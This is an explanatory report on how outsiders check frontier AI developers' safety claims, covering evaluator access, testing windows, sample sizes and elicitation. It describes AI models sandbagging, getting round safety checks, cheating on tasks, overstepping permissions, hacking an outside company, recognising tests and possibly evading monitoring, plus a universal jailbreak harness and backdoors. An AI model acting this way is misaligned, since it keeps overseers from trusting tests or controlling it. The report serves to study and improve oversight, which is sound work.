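# Fast independent checking of AI companies' safety claims before and after a model's release

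## What a safety claim says and when outsiders can check it

Companies that build the most capable AI models make safety claims, which are public statements that a model lacks a dangerous ability, behaves acceptably or has adequate safeguards. In independent checking, people outside the company try to find out whether those claims are true. Some test the model themselves, some read the company's evidence, and a few now work inside the company temporarily. Customers, insurers and governments rely on the claims but mostly cannot test them. The checkers depend on the company for much of what they need to see, and they have little time because within a few months a stronger model may replace the one they are studying.

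A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its results on a broad set of ability tests are no more than a year behind the best. The company that trains a model, called the developer, usually publishes a system card with it, a document that reports the developer's tests and the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model, which Anthropic offers to everyone as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to vetted customers as Mythos, with looser ones.

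A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual procedure. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

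A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that its models pose a stated level of risk. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covers the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, and Anthropic expects to publish a new one every three to six months. In the August 2026 edition, the argument about misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) has eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

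### Four kinds of claim

A developer can claim that a model cannot do something harmful, that it does not tend to, that safeguards prevent it, or that the company follows its own policy. The card for Fable 5.1 has examples of all four, and each kind would take quite different evidence to refute.

Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross a threshold called CB-2, meaning that it cannot stand in for the scarce experts whose skill is now the main obstacle to novel chemical and biological weapons. One sound demonstration that it can would refute this claim, but failed attempts cannot fully prove it, because a more skilled tester might have got more out of the model. (Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform at its best.) Nobody can run the demonstration with real weapons, so testers use substitute tasks, whose results need interpreting. In one exercise for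 the card, PhD biologists paired with specialists in language models planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. These results seem to count against the claim, but Anthropic kept to its judgement, "with some uncertainty", because the model had few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Another evaluator might have reached a different judgement from the same results.

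A claim about what a model tends to do is a claim about how often it does it. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal use had found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and no overtly malicious acts by Mythos 5.1, but had found the model getting round safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. One bad act can refute a claim that a model never does something, but refuting a claim that it rarely does so takes many observations in conditions close to ordinary use. Evaluation awareness makes these observations harder to get, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warned that a model able both to deceive and to recognise a test could look harmless until its release. There is some evidence that models adjust to their audience. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier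 AI development?* (September 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied whom the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models answered AI-company staff more cautiously.

When a model has a dangerous ability, the developer's case rests on safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a method of getting a model past its safeguards. A working one that someone else can repeat refutes the claim, and the most damaging kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on a whole set of forbidden questions. Anyone with an account can look for one by attacking the public product, but outsiders can't easily see whether the safeguards were running everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats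 with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic. Attacks on the public product would not have revealed this, and the public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in the August risk report.

To refute a company's claim that it follows its own rules, outsiders need evidence such as logs, dated decisions and interviews with staff. A little of this evidence is public. For example, anyone can see from the dates that Anthropic's second risk report came about six months after the first, roughly as promised. But only the company's files show whether staff finished the required tests before the launch decision, or whether a manager overruled them.

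### The course of a release

The table sets out the stages of a release in their usual order, with the outside checks that can act at each.

| Stage | What the developer does | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Saves checkpoints (versions of the unfinished model) and may start using them internally | Embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's |
| Internal tests | Measures abilities, behaviour and safeguards | Embedded evaluators |
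| Outside tests | Gives evaluators pre-deployment access | Testing before release; some paid challenges |
| Decision | Weighs the results and decides whether to release | Embedded evaluators; findings from the outside tests |
| Launch | Releases the model and publishes the system card | Evaluators' own reports; public analysis |
| Use | Watches for misuse and repairs flaws | Public retesting; bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw |
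| Later updates | Changes the model or its safeguards | Renewed testing; embedded evaluators |

Outside reviews of risk reports follow their own schedule because the reports cover a company rather than a launch. The expert panels and fast journal reviews used during the COVID-19 pandemic come from another field. The closest match for them in the table would be just after launch, when a claim becomes public and other specialists can read it.

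Companies often start using a model internally before they launch it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that, until recently, outside tests often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. One solution is to run checks that aren't tied to a launch, as the nonprofit evaluator METR did when it examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

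Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 itself, but it says that outside evaluators' input contributes to its risk judgements and its decision whether to launch.

A company's safety documents and safeguards can also change after a model's launch. Some changes are small, such as Anthropic's correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The day after publishing it, the company revised its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of that group's report. Other changes alter the product. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% two months after launch because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Tests of the biology safeguards from June therefore no longer applied to the product Anthropic offered in August. Brundage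 and colleagues warn that a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that auditors attach conditions to each conclusion and withdraw it when the conditions no longer hold.

### Testing, verifying and auditing

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, and the differences matter. Evaluation, in the narrow sense, means testing a model afresh, with methods the evaluator chooses. Verification means confirming whether a particular claim is true, in practice often by going through the developer's own evidence for it. An audit examines the company as well as the model: auditors use non-public information to verify its claims and to compare its practices with a standard. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation behind it.)

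The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways of verifying a developer's evidence. A checker can replicate a test, which may expose a coding error or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. A checker can also review the method, for instance by asking whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. A review on paper will miss faults that appear only when the test runs. Finally, a checker can accept the results and examine the reasoning from them to the conclusion that the model is safe.

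Whether outsiders review a developer's experiments or run their own depends partly on what is practical. For its model gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model would become if a malicious user retrained it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the big laboratories could run that experiment. OpenAI ran it and had outside assessors review the methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response to their comments, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead gave outside groups early checkpoints so they could run their own tests. Reviewing a developer's experiments takes fewer resources, but it confines assessors to the experiments the developer thought of. Outsiders who run their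 own tests avoid that restriction but are limited mainly by access and time.

Audits are meant to find faults like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters, which lay in the company's operations rather than in the model. But Krywko notes that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. When a company announces that it has been audited, readers can't tell from that word alone how much the auditor examined.

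### Why public documents cannot settle many claims

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The company gives the same reasons for blacking out passages in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld one appendix of the February 2026 report entirely.

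The security reason for redacting is hard to dispute, because a full account of how a filter fails also shows people how to beat it. The commercial reason is easier to overuse, and readers cannot judge whether a redaction was fair without seeing what was removed. Brundage and colleagues accept that much should stay confidential, and they point to further gaps. A company may use its most dangerous systems only internally, so outsiders have no product to test. Public documents also rarely give exact test conditions or show whether the company softened or held back a bad result.

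Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that, even before confidentiality becomes an issue, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. In the Fable 5.1 card, for example, "low" risk is compatible with almost any observation, whereas a single score of 4 would disprove the statement that no expert has yet scored a model at the level of a world-leading specialist on a published scale from 0 to 4. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Anthropic's arrangement, in which a few evaluators see the confidential material and publish reasoned conclusions, leaves everyone else more dependent on those few. Cotra concedes that some dependence is unavoidable. METR itself withheld its prompts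 and code when it reported on the Hugging Face incident.

### Speed, reliability and capture

This report compares checks on three measures. The measure of speed is time to first check, the number of days between a claim's publication and the first published independent assessment of it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A long critique of their system card by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), appeared on 11 November, so the time to first check was at most two days. The critique was a close reading of Anthropic's document, not a new test of the model, and any time to first check should be reported with the type of check it refers to. When evaluators test a model before launch and publish on launch day, the time to first check is zero days.

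Speed matters because a careful check can easily take longer than the gap between two models. Anthropic published system cards for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and for Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later. METR (2026) published its review of part of the February risk report on 8 May. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview a month earlier.

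A late check still has some value because new safety claims depend on earlier ones. In July, Anthropic based part of its safety case for Opus 5 on a comparison with Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low. In August, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, it raised its estimate of misalignment risk to low. An error in one assessment can therefore carry over into the next, and the sooner someone finds it, the fewer later claims will depend on it.

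A safety check's reliability depends on how often it makes two kinds of error. A false negative misses a real danger and may let a harmful model through. A false positive reports a danger that is not there, which may hold back a useful model and make the next warning easier to ignore. Counting either error requires learning the truth later by some other means, which may never happen for rare catastrophes. Disagreement among checkers can still be observed. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 for its system card, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0 out of 4. With a panel that small, the choice of experts could decide the result.

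Capture occurs when a checker's work shifts towards the interests of the party being checked, which can happen without dishonesty. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. OpenAI pays its outside assessors, though never on condition of a particular result, and it reviews and approves what they publish. Friendship can cause capture just as money can. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law whom Krywko interviewed, called the plan to seat auditors among a company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

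## Testing a model before release: access and time

Before a launch, the developer decides whether outsiders may test the model, which version they get and when their access ends. An evaluator that rejects the terms can test the public product later, but METR mostly works by arrangement with the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer and the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement.

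### From agreement to launch

Before a test starts, the evaluator and the company agree on terms. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, which let OpenAI share technical details that METR could not pass on. Agreements can also protect the evaluator. A company that stored an evaluator's questions could tune its next model to them, so evaluators want a promise that the company will not log the tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveys AI companies for its AI Safety Index, reports that Google DeepMind and xAI keep no record of evaluators' inputs and outputs. OpenAI offers the same on request, where technically feasible.

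Evaluators do as much as they can before they get access to the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), describes a form of preregistration in which staff write and review the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they connect to the model. They leave open only what depends on the particular model, such as the final wording of prompts.

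The company then gives evaluators access, usually through an API, which lets them query the model while it runs on the company's servers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI also provided a setup guide and its updated answers to a questionnaire about its internal practices.

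Testers may run only a few tests. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, it used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

Evaluators share preliminary findings while the company can still act on them, though it has little time to do so. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before OpenAI released the model. Companies handle these findings differently. Anthropic tried to reproduce outside groups' first results on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared them with its own investigations. Google DeepMind collects outside groups' analyses and raw data, has its own experts rate the severity of any harm,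 and writes the reports itself.

The last step is writing the text for the system card. METR drafted a summary of its Opus 5.5 test, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the result. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic wrote that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its own judgement on AI research. METR was more cautious in its text, saying that the work was preliminary and not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Someone who reads only the executive summary could easily mistake a narrow test for confirmation of Anthropic's judgement.

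Reports on outside tests now come out faster. METR's report on GPT-4o appeared 86 days after the model's launch in May 2024, whereas its reports on GPT-5 and Opus 5.5 came out on launch day. But even when outsiders test a model before its release, the company's staff may already be using it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff. xAI said that outside testing of Grok 4 ended before the model was widely deployed within the company.

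### What evaluators get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper separates them because a company can give evaluators plenty of one but little of another.

An evaluator with no access before launch has to test the commercial product. Its guardrails hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits may prevent enough runs for sound statistics. Black-box access before launch is better, particularly if it includes a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator can then tell whether a model is refusing to answer or is unable to. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on their skill at elicitation.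 Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

With grey-box access, an evaluator sees some of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token, or piece of text. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at all, while one with log-probabilities can calculate its probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. Grey-box access may also include fine-tuning, or training the model further on the evaluator's own data, which can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

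White-box access lets evaluators read and change a model's activations, the values it computes internally as it processes text. They can also use gradients, which show how small internal changes would alter the output. With these tools, they can look for internal signs that the model is lying, or alter the model to expose behaviour that no prompt had revealed.

The company's risk grows with each step up in access. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. If an evaluator's fine-tuning data or notes on a filter's weak points leaked, they would help attackers. With gradients and activations, a malicious evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model or even steal its weights. A company can reduce this danger by keeping the weights on its own servers or having evaluators work on site.

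Information about the model covers its training data, how the company deploys it, the company's own test results and the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal tests, minimal disclosure is a bare assertion, such as OpenAI telling METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Substantial disclosure adds methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure adds full reports and transcripts. An evaluator's conclusion can depend on this information. METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on too many tasks, so METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

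Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it allows | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including helpful-only versions and chain of thought; minimal information, with more on safeguards; at least 20 business days | Basic assurance; finding obvious weaknesses | Minor updates, or models that pose little risk |
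| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the safety filters' responses; descriptions of internal test methods; at least 20 business days | Better elicitation; targeted attacks on safeguards | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients and direct access to filters; full internal reports and details of training data; more than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate assessment | Step changes in ability, or launches that depend on the result |

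Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could offer AL2 today, since existing technical and legal safeguards can contain its risks. In practice, outside evaluators have mostly had less access. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai each reported that the deepest access they gave was black-box, with filters off or a helpful-only model. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

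Evaluators can't simply substitute one kind of access for another. A backdoor is very hard to find from a model's outputs alone, even for someone who has the full training data. Deeper access also takes time to use, so access to gradients is less useful than it seems if a company grants it for only five days.

### How long they get

Some published testing windows are the days an evaluator had access to the model, and others are the days it spent working. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

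*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so the details deserve some caution. The collection also leaves out the many tests with no published duration. All the rows below come from the collection except the last, which comes from METR's own account. A dash means there is no separate figure.

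| Model and launch | Evaluator | Access | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, to an earlier checkpoint | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Began four weeks before launch | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Began seven days before launch | Less than a week |
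| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Began 4 November | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | – | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Began 12 days before launch | Less than the 12 days |
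| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | – | 8 days, on two checkpoints |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI was counting working days. For GPT-5, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it had given anyone was between two and three weeks. That is closer to METR's three weeks of work than to the four weeks between the first checkpoint and the launch.

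Two documents suggest allowing 20 business days, or four working weeks, for a test. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025), which applies to the developers that sign it, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, makes a weaker claim, describing 20 business days as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems".

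Most of the tests in the table fall well short of the Code's 20 business days. A calendar week has only five, and METR's window for Opus 5.5, more than a year after the Code appeared, was half the Code's figure. GPT-5 comes closest, with 20 weekdays between METR's first checkpoint and the eve of the launch, but public documents do not show whether METR had access for that whole period. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least 20 days even for AL1, the lowest access level. If they are right, most of these tests were too short to meet AL1, however good the access to the model was.

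That doesn't establish that any company broke the Code. Charnock and colleagues concede that its text is open to interpretation, and the word "most" allows exceptions. Shorter tests can also be reasonable when a model differs little from its predecessor. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement and could build on an argument from its longer evaluation of GPT-5. This reasoning is weaker when a new model is much more capable, because the earlier evaluation may no longer apply.

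Some companies report longer windows. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it had given was three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five. Neither company named the evaluators, so outsiders can't confirm the figures or learn what the testers did. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before the model's launch in March 2023, though nobody has published how long each expert had access.

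According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing benchmarks and try basic attacks, but they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. More time lets them build tests for the particular model, fix faults in their own software and run each test enough times to trust the average.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

When evaluators have little time, they usually run a smaller test and list its limitations. But Apollo Research declined to give a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6.

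Anthropic launched the model on 5 February 2026. Apollo had received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January. That left eight full weekdays before the launch, and Apollo has indicated that its real testing time was shorter than the dates suggest. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments, so it decided against "any formal assessment" at that stage.

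Apollo Research's later paper, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), points to a likely reason its existing tests were not enough. It lists Opus 4.6 among the models that speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested. Running the same deception tests more often would not have solved that problem.

Apollo probably helped readers more by declining than it would have by giving a hurried assessment. In a system card, "Apollo found no serious problem" would have looked like reassurance, even with caveats. But Apollo's decision did not delay the launch, and the voluntary arrangement did not require Anthropic to wait for an answer.

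### Government institutes

UK AISI and CAISI test models before release under arrangements with the companies. UK AISI signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and began joint testing. Government evaluators can use national security information that private groups lack, which matters most when testing for risks from weapons and cyberattacks. Some developers have also given government evaluators more than black-box access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic let UK AISI and CAISI examine several versions of their safety filters, the filters' scores, and a record of known vulnerabilities. In China, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with a research academy under the industry ministry.

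UK AISI's early plan for coping with tight schedules had three tiers. Automated tests came first and took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the results were worrying, staff spent one to two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks and having experts probe the model. The most intensive tier, for large jumps in ability or alarming earlier results, took several weeks and could include studies of whether people do dangerous tasks better with the model's help.

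By that timetable, the institute's three working days with Opus 4.6 were enough to run automated tests but not to follow up a surprising result. The plan is old, and the institute may have sped up its tools since. The plan also acknowledges that a less intensive test may miss the danger that should have triggered a more intensive one.

Companies still use the institutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well its reasoning can be monitored. Mowshowitz discusses the institute's testing of Claude Mythos 5.2.

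### Why windows stay short, and what might lengthen them

Charnock and colleagues discuss several reasons a company may limit access, including security. Security explains limits on the depth of access better than limits on its length, because an evaluator who means to leak a secret can do so in the first week. Extra time does allow more queries, which could help someone reverse-engineer a model, but a company can cap queries, as Google DeepMind and xAI do.

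Staff time is also an obstacle. Someone at the company has to set up the access, answer technical questions and supervise the work, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, a practice borrowed from other industries. Standard terms such as AEF-1 would also reduce negotiation.

The hardest problem is that models keep changing until shortly before release. Evaluators who start four weeks early may test a model quite different from the released one, but waiting for the final version delays the launch. Anthropic found that some checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.5 did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomy. It could allow for this by taking the highest score from any checkpoint, but an outside group with a single checkpoint cannot. Frequent releases make scheduling tests even harder. Anthropic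 released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, so a four-week test of each final version would have overlapped with the next model's test or delayed its release.

UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions that closely resemble the one the company will release. Evaluators could then spend the last few days before release checking whether the results still hold. The idea is sensible, but the institute acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to define "sufficiently similar", and a late round of training could change the behaviour being tested.

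Other proposals would let evaluators do more with each day of testing. With log-probabilities, they need fewer runs to reach a statistically sound result. With more information about the model, they wouldn't have to rediscover what the company already knows. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get an equivalent of any access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Companies could provide this access in isolated environments or through accounts that expire automatically. Some of the privacy technology that would help is still cumbersome, especially at the scale of a frontier model.

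More time would not let evaluators answer every question. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that a future model might show fewer signs of misbehaviour because it had learned to evade the company's monitoring. METR believes a traditional test before release cannot rule this out, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

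## How far a short test can be trusted

A model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour is the hardest case for an evaluator, but short tests also fail in more ordinary ways. They can miss a danger because the evaluator made too few attempts or didn't draw out the model's full abilities. They can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks, for instance when it finds the answers instead of working them out.

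### Rare failures and small samples

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of trials, and an evaluator runs n independent trials. The chance that the model never misbehaves in those trials is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it misbehave at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 trials on average, an evaluator who runs 500 trials has only a 39% chance of seeing it happen.

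| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 100 trials | In 500 trials | In 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

The same formula gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n on the true failure rate when an evaluator sees no failures in n trials. For 300 trials that limit is about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day for a model that does a million tasks a day.

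OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. A score of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of almost 6% if the test had 50 trials, and 0.3% if it had 1,000. Showing that the rate fell takes far fewer trials than showing that it is close to zero. A model that still overstepped 48% of the time would have only about a 1 in 700 chance of completing ten trials without overstepping.

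These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated runs of one task are far from independent. METR runs each of its software tasks six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, running every task six times makes the estimate of its average success rate about as precise as running 40% more tasks once each.

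The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the model will face, but evaluators choose their trials. People looking for jailbreaks use hostile prompts far more often than ordinary users do, so their success rate will overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. A confidence interval applies only to situations like the ones in the test, and running more trials doesn't extend it to situations nobody thought to test.

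Tests of ability differ from real use too, mostly because evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two models and four others on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of AI capabilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use. He estimated that the benchmark-based figures were 33 and 41 times the companies' own. Those multiples are rough, because Naam converted scores on one scale into estimates on another, but like Hong's result they suggest that tests overstate ability in real use. For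 a safety claim, overestimating a model's ability is less dangerous than underestimating it, because it leads to more caution.

### Getting enough out of the model

When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it poor tools or too little time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) discusses at length the "harness", the software that supplies a model's tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness preserved the relevant context as the task grew longer, so an evaluator whose harness lacked that feature would have underrated the model.

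A test's result also depends on the budget the model is given. When UK AISI raised a model's allowance in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report a score that is still rising as a lower bound. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $20, a success costs $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

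Weak elicitation also produces false negatives in tests of safeguards. UK AISI used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5. The harness stored a pattern that got past the safeguards and reused it across turns. This produced a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. A tester who only typed prompts by hand might well have reported that the safeguards held. OpenAI also warns of the opposite error, in which testers with an unrealistically large budget make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

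A score can also be too low because the model refused some tasks or because some tasks were broken, for example by a missing file. Contamination can make it too high, since the model may have seen the answers in training or be able to find them online. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that almost two thirds of the tasks METR used from the HCAST collection carry some risk of contamination, and that around a third have solutions in models' training data.

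Even a well-run test can also mislead if the evaluator has a different version of the model from the one released. An early checkpoint will usually be less capable than the released model, because later training tends to add ability. Its behaviour could differ in either direction. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the rate at which the model said it suspected it was being tested rose from 20% to 80%. An outsider with an early checkpoint would have studied a model much less likely to voice this suspicion than the one Anthropic released.

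### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell a test from ordinary use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test, and a model's skill was the chance that a random test transcript would score higher than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

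A model's measured level of this skill depends on how it is questioned. Using the same questions for every model underestimated some models' scores by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each. They also found that every model they asked judged conversations written by Claude models more lifelike than those written by other companies' models. A study that doesn't account for this can rank the models in the wrong order.

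Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested. Nobody asks during a real test, but *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites evidence from models' internals that they often consider the question anyway. Researchers found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% in real conversations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the awareness that models express in writing as only a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

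Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. When Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to suppress statements that it was being tested, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that another team using the same technique found effects that varied in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

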